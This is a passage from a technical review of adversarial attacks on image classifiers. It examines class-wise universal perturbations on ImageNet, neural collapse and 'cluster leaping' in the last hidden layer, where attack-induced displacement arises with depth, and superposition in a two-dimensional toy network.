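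Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training fits the hardest images only by memorizing them. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, but a network that had never seen them got 0%. They don't use step counts to rank difficulty, but images that a network keeps misclassifying probably have a low κ, so GAIRAT would give them some of its largest weights.

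Training that concentrates on images near the boundary may work better if it excludes those far on the wrong side. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked only a quarter of each training batch, favouring images whose margin was close to zero in either direction. A confidently misclassified image was therefore unlikely to be selected, whereas GAIRAT gives it the maximum weight. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 40.25%, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image and 30.23% when they chose the quarter at random. Training time fell from 256 to 199 minutes. Those accuracies come only from PGD, under which GAIRAT also looked strong.

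## The classes an attack passes through on ImageNet

In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) recorded the labels that ImageNet pictures received as an attack moved them from one class to another. Their attack adds the same perturbation to every picture in a class, so it tracks a group of images rather than a single one.

### One perturbation for a whole class

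The attack starts from a source class, a target label and a perturbation p of zero. In each iteration, it draws a random batch, half from the source class and half from other classes. It subtracts p from every image and clips the results to the range from 0 to 255. It then computes

ξ = ½ (average of ∇J(source image, target label) + δ · average of ∇J(other image, its true label)),

where δ puts the two kinds of gradient on the same scale. Subtracting ξ pushes the source images towards the target label and keeps the other images in their own classes.

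Every batch contains different images, which makes ξ noisy, so the attack keeps running averages of ξ and of its squared entries, as the Adam optimizer does. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, scales the result so that its largest entry is 1, and adds it to p. The run ends when a chosen share of the source images has the target label.

BIM and PGD follow the gradient of one image and move nearly every pixel value by the full step size. Here most values move by less than the maximum, and the direction is a compromise between many images, so an image may move away from the target for a while.

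A single perturbation can give most images of one class the label of another. With an L∞ limit of 15 on the 0-to-255 scale, one perturbation gave the target label to 86.4% of unseen source images on MobileNet-V2, a compact ImageNet network, averaged over ten conversions such as Ostrich to Zebra. The perturbations also gave the target label to 37.1% of images from other classes, although part of the attack was meant to prevent this. Sharing one perturbation across all classes is harder. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) reports that a single perturbation for 100 classes left many of them with high accuracy, while a separate one for each class greatly lowered accuracy on all of them.

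### Twenty conversions between five vehicles

To explore the class regions, Akhtar and colleagues removed the limit on p. They took five vehicle classes, with 965 training images each, and ran the attack on MobileNet-V2 until 95% of the source images had the target label. They used the L2 norm of p as the distance a class travels to enter the target region and stay there. The table gives the means of three runs:

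| From | To Space Shuttle | To Steam Locomotive | To Airship | To School Bus | To Life Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | – | 4,364.4 | 4,118.3 | 4,679.4 | 5,039.1 |
| Steam Locomotive | 5,406.8 | – | 4,954.7 | 5,845.2 | 5,680.2 |
| Airship | 3,586.4 | 3,992.7 | – | 3,929.5 | 3,937.8 |
| School Bus | 7,448.8 | 6,322.8 | 6,586.8 | – | 5,976.5 |
| Life Boat | 5,200.4 | 5,173.0 | 5,121.5 | 5,690.9 | – |

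Turning airships into school buses took a perturbation with a norm of 3,929.5, and the reverse took 6,586.8, which is 68% more. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these norms correspond to typical changes of about 10 and 17 per pixel value. Across repeated runs, the norms varied by about 50 and 165, far less than the difference between the two directions. Other pairs were nearly symmetric. For example, the norms for the two directions between School Bus and Life Boat differed by only 5%.

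Most of the asymmetry comes from the source class. The average norm ranges from 3,862 for conversions out of Airship to 6,584 for those out of School Bus, but only from 4,963 to 5,411 when grouped by target. The target averages are not quite comparable, because the one for School Bus excludes conversions out of School Bus, which have the largest average norm. Modeling each norm as the sum of a source effect and a target effect corrects for this, and gives source effects that span about 2,860 and target effects that span about 560. In this model, Airship is the easiest class both to leave and to enter, and School Bus is the hardest.

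An earlier paper, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), found something similar when it tracked the class probabilities of single images during targeted attacks on handwritten digits. Attacks between difficult pairs of classes needed a larger change to leave the source class, but the further change needed to reach the target was about the same for all pairs.

### Reading the log of labels

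At each iteration of these runs, Akhtar and colleagues also recorded the most common label among the source images, excluding the source label. In the six sequences they published, the intermediate labels were mostly other means of transport, and the exceptions occurred when the target was School Bus. They conclude that regions of classes with similar meanings lie close together.

The experiment used only vehicles, chosen to illustrate this clustering, so it has no comparison group. Conversions between vehicles and animals would help show whether the intermediate classes are neighbours of the source, the target or both.

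The log can also list classes in an order that no image followed. Suppose that after 20 iterations, 10 of 100 airship images are labeled "fire engine" and the other 90 are still labeled "airship". After 40 iterations, the same 10 are still labeled "fire engine", but 70 of the others have changed directly from "airship" to "school bus". The log then lists "fire engine, school bus", although no image moved from the first class to the second. Because the log omits the source label, its early entries may describe only a few images.

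### Compact and spread-out regions

Akhtar and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the shapes of the regions. They suggest that Airship's region is like a blob and its images move together, while School Bus's region is flat, widely spread, and farther from Space Shuttle than from Life Boat. They think this spread also lets School Bus attract unrelated intermediate labels.

The norms do not behave like distances between regions. School buses needed a larger perturbation to become space shuttles (7,448.8) than to become life boats (5,976.5), which would put School Bus farther from Space Shuttle than from Life Boat. But space shuttles needed a smaller perturbation to become school buses (4,679.4) than life boats did (5,690.9), which would put School Bus closer to Space Shuttle.

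Asymmetry can also arise when two regions have exactly the same shape. For example, on a single axis with the boundary at 0, airships might be spread evenly between −2 and −1, and school buses evenly between 1 and 5. If all the images in a class shift by the same amount, that shift must be 1.95 to carry 95% of the airships across, but 4.8 to carry 95% of the buses. The regions are mirror images, and the closest image on each side is 1 away from the boundary, so the difference comes from how the images are distributed inside their regions. Such an asymmetry is consistent with the idea that airships move together, but it doesn't show how large or flat either region is.

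Using the same perturbation for every image can also make it longer. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) describes this requirement as a constraint. If half the images cross a class boundary after moving a distance of 1 in one direction, and the rest after moving 1 in a perpendicular direction, a perturbation that works for all of them needs a length of 1.41. The unlimited version of the attack also does nothing to keep p short, and clipping can make an image move less than the norm of p. The norm is therefore only an upper bound on how far 95% of the images had to move, and probably a very loose one.

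A region that is easy to leave can also have different shapes. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) found that on one CIFAR-10 network, ship images were easy to push into other classes, while other images were hard to turn into ships. It suggests that the ship region is long and thin, with natural images near the edge, which is almost the opposite of a blob. Most other class pairs in the study were roughly symmetric. This gives some reason to suspect that sharing contributes to the asymmetry on ImageNet, though the study counted successful attacks and did not compare distances.

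The size of class regions can't alone explain which wrong labels dominate. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found that a single perturbation for all of ImageNet sent most images to a few dominant labels, and hypothesized that these labels occupy large regions. But *Almost for Free* (2026) found that the dominant labels can change while the regions stay the same. It applied one shared image filter to ImageNet pictures and counted the wrong labels a ResNet gave them. When the filter could change the pictures only slightly, "window screen" accounted for 39.1% of the successful attacks. With a looser limit, "swing" led with 20.1%, and no label was in the top five under both limits.

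How easily an attack reaches a given class also depends on the network. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), shared perturbations aimed at the CIFAR-100 class "road" succeeded on 14.6% of images with a ResNet but on 93.1% with a vision transformer. For "bicycle", the rates were 95.3% and 97.4%. Since the vehicle norms come only from MobileNet-V2, other networks may well rank the five classes differently.

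Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured the extent of class regions more directly. They searched random flat slices of the input space for points that the network confidently assigned to a chosen class. The fewer dimensions a slice needs before the search succeeds, the more dimensions the region extends in. All ten CIFAR-10 regions had an effective dimension above 3,000, out of a possible 3,072. "Blob" is therefore a poor description of any of these regions as a whole, though they could still differ in shape near real images. Measuring the Airship and School Bus regions this way would be a better test than the norm of p.

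### Which classes single images reach

Attacks on individual images also tend to end in related classes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) reports how networks other than the one attacked labeled 289,244 adversarial examples made with PGD and another iterative attack. About 71% of the wrong labels were among the five most likely for the clean image. Of the examples made from pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6% received another canine label, although canines make up only 13% of the classes. Errors within a group were less common for artifacts, which include vehicles. Labels from other networks do not show which boundary PGD crossed on the attacked network.

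More recent results come mainly from networks trained to resist attacks. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong labels under attack cluster on particular classes, and that images from one class were especially likely to be mislabeled as one other class. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) describes an extreme case in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, where errors from several classes all fell into a single class. Errors on ordinary photographs were more evenly spread.

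In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) investigated which class lies next to an attacked image. They attacked the image a second time, pushing it away from its wrong label until the label changed, without using the true label. For untargeted BIM on ImageNet, the new label was the true class in 99.9% of cases. The second change to the image was only about 0.4% as large as the first, so the first attack had left the images just across the boundary.

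They also aimed BIM at classes that the network ranked lower on the clean image. A second attack returned the image to its true class in 99.7% of cases when the first target was the second most likely class, and in 92.4%, 89.5% and 85.7% for the third, fourth and fifth. Most of these images were therefore still next to the region of their true class. In the remaining cases, a third class may lie in between, or the second attack may have pushed the image in a poor direction, but the success rates don't show which.

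Even for the fifth most likely class, BIM's changes had an average L2 norm of 0.334 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 85 on the scale used for the vehicles. The shared perturbations had norms 42 to 87 times as large. The networks and targets differ, but the gap shows that the norm of a shared perturbation can be a poor estimate of the distance from a single image to a boundary. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports experiments in which the small extra change needed to force a particular wrong label on a single image shrank as image resolution rose.

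Recording an image's label at every step of an attack can reveal an intermediate class that the final label doesn't show. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) followed a handwritten 1 through a ten-step targeted attack toward the label 8. The network classified it as a 1 for the first eight steps, as a 4 after the ninth, and as an 8 after the tenth, with a probability of 99.3%. Because the 4 appeared at only one step, an attack with a larger step size might have skipped it.

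The sequence of classes depends on the direction of the path as well as on which regions are close. *Multi-attacks* (2023) demonstrates this with a single perturbation that gives an image a different label, chosen in advance, when added once, twice, three times and so on. Each label also holds for a range of strengths around its multiple, so a straight line in that direction passes through part of each chosen region. An image has so many class regions around it that an attacker can make it pass through unrelated classes in almost any order.

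## From one class centre to another in the last hidden layer

In input space, many irregular class regions surround a single image. The last hidden layer of a long-trained network is much more orderly, because the examples of each class cluster around their own centre and the centres are evenly spaced. An attacked image's position in this layer can therefore be described by its direction and distance from a few fixed points. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured these positions after an iterative attack.

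### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described this orderly arrangement in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It develops when training continues well after the network has learned to classify every training image correctly. It has four parts:

- The representations of each class's training images gather at one point, the class centre.
- Measured from the average of all representations, the centres have equal lengths, and every pair of centres is separated by the same angle.
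- The last layer's weight list for each class points in the same direction as that class's centre.
- The network gives each image the label of the nearest centre.

The angle follows from the second property. Let each centre μ have length 1. The centres add up to zero, because their own average is the origin. Multiplying this sum by any one centre gives

1 + (C − 1) cos θ = 0,

where C is the number of classes and θ the angle between two centres. The cosine is therefore −1/(C − 1), which gives 96.4° for ten classes and 90.6° for 100. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is a regular simplex, and ten centres need at least nine dimensions. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) assumes enough dimensions for this shape and equal numbers of training images per class, and notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice.

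Real networks approach this ideal to different degrees. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse takes long training, though the trend appears earlier. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual training length on two image and two text datasets. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on MNIST. The spread within classes fell below a relaxed threshold only after about 400 passes through the training data, and did not reach a stricter one within 800.

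Su and colleagues trained their networks for 400 passes, long enough for the training images to collapse, but the test images did not collapse. Other researchers had already found the same difference.

### Any two regions share a boundary

In the ideal arrangement, the weights of each class match its centre and the constants are equal, so the score of class k at a representation z is simply μ_k · z. At the centre of class 1, that class scores 1 and each of the other nine scores −1/9, or −0.111. Now let the representation move in a straight line to the centre of class 2, so that after a fraction t of the way it is at

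z = (1 − t) μ_1 + t μ_2.

| Fraction of the way | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Score of every other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.111 | −0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.722 | 0.167 | −0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.444 | −0.111 |
| 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.722 | −0.111 |
| 1 | −0.111 | 1.000 | −0.111 |

Classes 1 and 2 tie at the midpoint, well ahead of every other class. The calculation is the same for any two classes, so all 45 pairs of regions share a boundary, and a path between two centres need not pass through a third class. By contrast, ten wedges around a point on a flat page each share an edge with only two others.

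A path can still visit a third class if it bends far enough. The two centres are 1.49 apart, and the nearest point of a third region is 0.43 from their midpoint, so a path would have to swerve by more than a quarter of the distance between the centres. Karimi and colleagues often met third classes between CIFAR-10 images, but they searched along straight lines in input space, not in the representation, so their finding doesn't contradict the simplex.

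In an ideal simplex, all nine wrong class centres are equally far from the true one, so the simplex can't explain why attacked images so often receive the label of a related class. That pattern must come from the earlier layers or from small departures from the simplex.

### Where ten steps lead on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked the training images of two convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18, each trained three times. The attack took ten steps with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. They call it PGD, but it is BIM because it starts from the clean image. Most of the ten steps probably came after the image had crossed the class boundary, since Doldo and colleagues' attack, with the same ratio of step size to budget, typically needed only three steps to cross on an undefended ImageNet network.

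The attack gave every training image a wrong label. By contrast, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the simplex.

When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true label, the images of each class were widely scattered, and the ten class averages no longer formed a regular shape. The scatter is unsurprising if one class's images have moved to several wrong classes. If each class's images had spread evenly over the nine wrong centres, their average would have been −μ/9, where μ is the true centre, and the ten averages would have formed a small inverted simplex. The absence of this shape suggests that some wrong classes received far more images than others, as do the uneven counts of predicted labels.

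When Su and colleagues grouped the same images by predicted label, the average of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean centre of the wrong class. They compare the angles with 0.2 radians, or 11.4°, which is small next to the 96.4° between different centres. They call this movement "cluster leaping". The averages had uneven lengths, however, so they did not coincide with the clean centres. The results on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet were similar.

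An average can point at a centre even if few individual images are close to it. Suppose each image in a group has a representation of length 1 at 45° to the centre, with the sideways parts in random directions. The sideways parts cancel, so the average points at the centre and has a length of 0.71. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has hundreds of dimensions and the simplex occupies only nine of them, so representations can move sideways in many directions without affecting the label. This scatter could also explain some of the uneven lengths.

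### Why a high loss does not imply a wrong centre

An untargeted attack only raises the loss on the true label. Su and colleagues point out that a successful attack should therefore move the representation out of alignment with the true class's weights, but it isn't obvious in advance that the representation will align with the weights of a wrong class.

In the ideal simplex, increasing the loss need not move an example towards the centre of a wrong class. Directly opposite the true centre, at −μ_y, the true class scores −1 and each of the other nine scores 0.111. At the centre of a wrong class, that class scores 1 and the true class scores −0.111. The highest-scoring wrong class leads the true class by 1.11 in both places, but all nine wrong classes have this lead at −μ_y and only one has it at the wrong centre, so the loss is higher at −μ_y.

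If the logits are large, a representation of length 1 has the highest loss when it points halfway between these two directions, along μ_k − μ_y for some wrong class k. In that direction, the lead is 1.49 and the angle to the wrong centre is 41.8°.

The gradient partly explains why the attacks move a representation from one class centre to another. At the true centre, all wrong classes have equal probabilities, and the loss rises fastest in the direction directly away from that centre. Once one wrong class k becomes more probable than the others, softmax gives it most of the weight, and the steepest direction turns towards μ_k − μ_y, which points from the true centre to the centre of class k.

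But the loss keeps rising beyond that centre, so the path can continue past it. A representation that went twice as far would be at 2μ_k − μ_y, which is 25° away from the direction of the wrong centre and has a length of 2.3. A real attack also changes pixels instead of moving the representation freely. The small angles that Su and colleagues measured are therefore a finding about trained networks and don't follow from the loss alone.

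### Choosing the destination

Uneven group sizes make the untargeted results harder to interpret, because a simplex requires balanced classes. Su and colleagues therefore also ran targeted attacks that pushed images of class 1 towards class 2, images of class 2 towards class 3, and so on, with the last class pushed towards class 1. Every attack succeeded, so each class gained as many images as it lost.

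The angles between the averages of the attacked groups were nearly equal and matched those of the clean simplex. The averages were again uneven in length, and the individual images did not cluster tightly. The paper's introduction says the attacked points end almost exactly at the target centre, which is true of their average direction but not of the lengths or the spread. Closeness to the target is less surprising here than in the untargeted case, because this attack explicitly raises the target's probability.

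### What training against the attack changes

In the ordinary networks, the earlier layers can turn a tiny change in pixels into a move from one class centre to another, so placing the centres as far apart as possible, in a simplex, does not protect the networks from attacks. Some early work on neural collapse had suggested that it would. *CÆNL* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from Su and colleagues' results and treats robustness as separate from how compact the clean representations are. *3D-ANC* (2025) nevertheless builds a defence around evenly spaced class centres, for networks that recognize objects from 3D point clouds.

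Adversarial training largely removed the displacement on training images. Su and colleagues continued training until the networks classified all of these images correctly, both clean and attacked. The clean and attacked representations then formed the same simplex, though the attacked ones were more spread out. During training, the angle between each class's clean and attacked centres first grew and then shrank. Su and colleagues explain that the attack had little effect while the network was still inaccurate, and became more successful as clean clusters began to form.

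The result does not extend to test images. Su and colleagues report that fewer than 40% of attacked test images kept their correct labels, and that their representations did not form a simplex.

TRADES is an exception even on the training images. It minimizes

J(x, y) + β · KL(p(x), p(x_adv)),

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for an image and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second rewards similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy, whatever the true label is, and the attack used in training tries to make this term as large as possible. With β = 6, both terms fell towards zero, but the relative spread within classes was about ten times as large as after ordinary adversarial training. The centres did not form a simplex either. A network can therefore learn to resist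 attacks on its training images without neural collapse.

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) plotted the last-hidden-layer representations of attacked test images that still cross the class boundary. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar representations close together. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, trucks that PGD had caused the network to classify as birds appeared in the middle of the real birds. On an adversarially trained network, some were separate from the birds, but most were still among them.

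The distance between two representations is measured here as one minus their cosine similarity. The average distance from misclassified attacked images to clean images of the wrong class is then divided by the average distance among those clean images. A ratio of 1 means the attacked images are, on average, no farther from the class's members than those members are from each other. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was 1.053 at a budget of 8/255 and 1.007 at 25/255. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it was just below 1.

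According to these ratios, the attacked images lie among the members of the wrong class but not at its centre. An image at the centre would have a ratio below 1, and close to 0.5 if the class is compact. Mao and colleagues report the ratio only for networks with some form of robust training, so their evidence for the ordinary network is the t-SNE picture.

They then added a term to adversarial training that acts on this displacement. For an attacked image a, a clean image p of its true class and a nearby clean image n of another class, the term is

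max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m),

where D is the distance between representations and m is a margin. It is zero only when the attacked image is closer to its own class than to the other by at least m. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD with 20 restarts from 45.21% to 50.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.14% to 86.21%. The ratio at 8/255 rose only from 1.053 to 1.093, so the attacked images that still crossed remained close to the wrong class. Mao and colleagues could not check the gain with AutoAttack, which did not exist yet.

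### The displacement builds up with depth

To see where in the network the displacement happens, Su and colleagues computed the class centres of the clean training images at several layers. At each of these layers, they gave every attacked image the label of the nearest centre. In early layers, these labels were correct for about 40% of attacked images from both the training and test sets, although the network misclassified almost all of them. The labels' accuracy fell quickly with depth.

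Attacked images were also about as tightly grouped as clean ones in the early layers, where Su and colleagues describe the two as indistinguishable. If they are, most of the classifier's errors come from the poor separation of classes in those layers, and the classifier would make many of the same errors on clean images. The 40% is evidence that the displacement is still small at that depth, but it doesn't mean that the early layers would resist an attack aimed at them.

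Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, tried to turn this effect into a defence. They measured the cosine similarity between each CIFAR-10 test image and the class centres at every block of the network. Clean images became steadily more similar to their own class's centre with depth, while images attacked with 20 steps of Auto-PGD moved away from it. They classified images with a low overall similarity to every class as attacked, then chose labels for those images by a vote across three middle blocks.

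On a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under attack from 4.9% to 46.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.24% to 80.01%. An adversarially trained copy reached 50.74% under attack and 78.48% on clean images. Results were similar on a ResNet-20 with more strongly collapsed layers, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on strong collapse.

Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness, but their attack raised only the loss at the final output and was not designed to fool the middle blocks or the detector. The defence still needs testing with an adaptive attack. They also used accuracy under the same attack to choose the blocks. The experiment is more useful as a measurement of where the displacement occurs than as evidence of robustness.

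*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) shows the same build-up in individual pairs of clean and attacked images. It uses CIFAR-10 test images attacked with 100 steps of Auto-PGD, with a separate t-SNE map for each layer. A clean image and its attacked copy count as overlapping if they are closer to each other on the map than the clean image is to any clean image of another class.

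Nearly all pairs overlapped in the first layers and almost none did in the last. On a 28-layer WideResNet with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the overlap was almost zero after the first block of the final group. With an L2 budget of 0.5, it lasted one block longer. The overlap changed less regularly in the other network, which an evolutionary search had designed. Under the L∞ attack, it fell sharply at an early layer, returned to nearly 1 and then dropped to zero. The dip may not reflect real movement away and back, because each layer has its own t-SNE map and t-SNE distorts distances.

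### Steering the representation directly

BIM and PGD change the representation only as a side effect of raising the loss. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, made the representation itself the target. They took a source image and a guide image, usually from another class, and searched for an altered image x that minimizes

‖φ(x) − φ(guide)‖²,

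where φ is the output of a chosen layer. No pixel value could differ from the source by more than a fixed limit, usually 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Sabour and colleagues applied this method to the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, using 100 random pairs of ImageNet images. None of the altered images kept the source's label, and 95% received the guide's label, although the search never used labels. On average, the distance from the altered image's representation to the guide's was 12% of the original distance between source and guide. In 71% of cases, the altered image's representation had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide's.

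A small change in pixels can therefore bring an image's representation close to that of almost any other image, which is a stronger result than reaching another class region. The method also worked on networks with random weights. With one type of random initialization, the remaining distance was again 12%, so the vulnerability may come partly from the architecture. The method was less reliable on low-resolution images and handwritten digits, where it sometimes required visible changes.

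Sabour and colleagues compared these images with ones from Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which targets a label. They counted the units that were active for both the source and the altered image, as a share of those active for either:

| Layer of CaffeNet | Attack on the representation | Attack on the label |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolution | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolution | 33% | 70% |
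| Last hidden layer | 12% | 39% |

Both attacks changed the later layers more than the earlier ones, but the attack on the label preserved more of the source's pattern at every depth. Its images also fitted less well among the natural images around them. This may be because an attack designed to find a small change need not go far past the boundary, while BIM usually continues. The two results therefore don't rule out the small angles that Su and colleagues found.

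A vision transformer shows a similar progression. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) attacked 500 ImageNet images on a 12-layer transformer, again by steering each image's final representation towards that of a target image. They followed the class token, the part of the representation that the transformer uses for classification. Its similarity to the clean image was high in layers 0 to 2 and declined gradually in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11 it fell sharply, while similarity to the target rose.

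Islam and colleagues infer that the early layers already contain the critical changes in a hidden form. That must be true in a basic sense, because every later layer depends on the earlier ones. But an attack designed to move the final representation towards a target is bound to end near it, so the experiment doesn't show whether BIM or PGD would move a transformer's representation to a wrong class centre.

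### Near the wrong class but still distinguishable

Several studies have found signs of the attack in the representations of attacked images, which would not be there if the images settled exactly among the clean images of the wrong class. In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) traced how strongly each pixel of an image contributes to the feature maps of a VGG-16 (a feature map is the grid of outputs from one filter). For each of the network's 5,696 feature maps, they recorded the share of the image's area that contributes to it most strongly. The resulting list describes the image's route through 18 layers.

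One comparison used 400 groups of three CIFAR-10 images: an original, its attacked copy and a clean target image from the class the network assigned to the attacked copy. In one example, where a deer was misclassified as an airplane, the attacked image's route moved away from the original and towards the target in deeper layers. Over the whole route, however, attacked images were farther from their targets than the originals were, even though the originals and targets belonged to different classes.

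This does not contradict cluster leaping. The list covers all 18 layers, so an attacked image can take an unusual route through them and still end near the wrong class. Lyu and colleagues also used FGSM, whose single large step may leave different traces than BIM or PGD.

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, compared one-step and iterative attacks. For each of several layers, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the representations of clean images. A large reconstruction error therefore meant that a representation was unlike normal data. FGSM images became unusual in early layers, while PGD images stayed within the normal range for several layers and stood out most in the last ones.

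The reconstruction error was also much more useful for detecting attacks than the representation's position within the range of normal data. Wójcik and colleagues conclude that attacks mainly push images away from normal data rather than around within it. This fits the uneven lengths and wide spread that Su and colleagues found around the wrong centres. In Valentim and colleagues' final-layer map of the WideResNet, attacked images formed scattered clusters of mixed true labels, apart from the clean images. Either sideways scatter or an attack that continues past the wrong centre could produce this pattern.

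### The steps between the end points

"Leaping" describes the difference between a clean image's representation and its position after ten steps. Su and colleagues did not report the positions after steps one to nine. The representation could move straight from the centre of class 1 to the centre of class 2, crossing one boundary, or pass through the centre of class 3 first, crossing two. The final angle would be the same either way. The simplex makes the direct route possible but is not evidence that attacks take it.

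The main measurements come from training images, which start almost exactly at their class centres. Test images are more spread out, so some start much closer to a boundary, and the direction to the nearest wrong class may vary between images. The average displacement from one class centre to another is therefore a poor guide to the paths that test images take under attack.

Wójcik and colleagues came closer to following a path. They perturbed a single clean image in a straight line, increasing the perturbation up to twice the usual budget, and recorded the reconstruction error as it grew. The image moved gradually away from the normal data in the hidden layers. But their plots do not show its distance from any class centre, and a straight line through input space does not follow the turns of a BIM or PGD path.

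## A network with a two-dimensional hidden layer

If a hidden layer has only two dimensions, a plot can show the whole path of an attack without projection. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained a small network of this kind to distinguish seven classes and attacked it with PGD. They argue that networks can become vulnerable because they store more features than a layer has dimensions.

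### Superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction. The more of the property an input has, the further its hidden point lies along that direction. A layer with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other, so if it represents more than m features, their directions cannot all be at right angles. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a single decoder, a function that reads the features from the hidden point, can recover each one to a stated accuracy.

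Overlap causes interference, meaning one feature changes the reading of another. If two directions of length 1 are 51.4° apart, a value of 1 for the first feature adds 0.62 to the reading of the second. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because few are active at the same time.

### The task and the network

Each class has its own group of input values, and the true class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Seven classes with three inputs each give 21 inputs. During training, each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

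The main version of the network is entirely linear, with no ReLU and no added constants. After training, the inputs of a class share nearly the same hidden direction. If v_j is that direction and s_j the sum of the class's inputs, the hidden point is

h = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + … + s_7 v_7.

Stevinson and colleagues found that the last layer reads each class along the same direction, so the logit of class j is v_j · h. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy was 34% when every input value was active and 98% when only 2% were. At the lower density, about four in five nonzero input vectors have just one active value, so there is little chance of interference.

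An exact rule determines the true class in this task, so the researchers could recompute it after each attack, whereas with photographs a person has to judge whether the true class has changed. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true class.

### Seven directions in a plane

The geometry is simplest if the seven directions have length 1 and are equally spaced. Neighbouring directions are then 51.4° apart, and each class region is a wedge that extends 25.7° to either side of its direction. All seven wedges meet at the origin, where every logit is zero.

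An input with a single value of 1 in class 1 and zeros everywhere else has the hidden point v_1. This point is in the middle of the first wedge, and the nearest boundary is sin 25.7° = 0.434 away.

An attack reaches that boundary by adding up small changes to all 21 inputs. As Stevinson and colleagues prove, the most effective change under an L2 limit, for moving from class j towards class k, alters input i in proportion to

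v_i · (v_k − v_j).

The difference v_k − v_j is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The attack therefore raises an input if its direction points across the boundary and lowers it if its direction points back. To move the example input just to the boundary with class 2, the changes are:

| Class | Direction | Change to each of its three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true class) | 0° | −0.018 |
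| 2 (wrong class) | 51.4° | +0.018 |
| 3 | 102.9° | +0.040 |
| 4 | 154.3° | +0.032 |
| 5 | 205.7° | 0 |
| 6 | 257.1° | −0.032 |
| 7 | 308.6° | −0.040 |

About 89% of the movement comes from inputs that belong to neither class 1 nor class 2. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 7, whose directions are almost parallel to the required shift. The true class is still clearly class 1, with a sum of 0.95 compared with 0.12 for class 3, the next highest. (The calculation allows inputs to fall slightly below zero.)

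The total change has an L2 norm of 0.134. If the network had seven hidden dimensions and kept the classes at right angles, only the inputs of classes 1 and 2 would matter, and the change would have to be three times as large. At that size the two sums would be equal, so any further change would also alter the true class, and the result would no longer be an adversarial example.

Under an L∞ limit, every input except those of class 5 changes by the same amount, and 0.033 per input is enough to reach the boundary.

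### The published attacks

Stevinson and colleagues plotted several attacks on a network with seven classes and a two-dimensional hidden layer. An L2 attack changed the network's answer from class 4 to class 3, and an L∞ attack on a less sparse input changed it from class 6 to class 4. Each figure shows the input's position in the hidden layer before and after the attack, with arrows for the class directions, next to the original and changed input values.

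In the main example, the attack moved an input from class 2 to class 6. The signs and sizes of the changes followed the directions of the arrows, as the formula predicts, even though the changes looked arbitrary.

With uncorrelated inputs, the order of the classes around the origin differs between training runs, so the class numbers do not indicate how far the points moved around the plane. Classes 6 and 4 may well have been neighbours.

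### Crossing the classes in between

Each wedge borders only two others, so just seven of the 21 pairs of classes share a boundary. A path from class 1 to class 4 has to pass through classes 2 and 3, through classes 7, 6 and 5, or through the origin. In the simplex in the previous section, every pair of classes shares a boundary.

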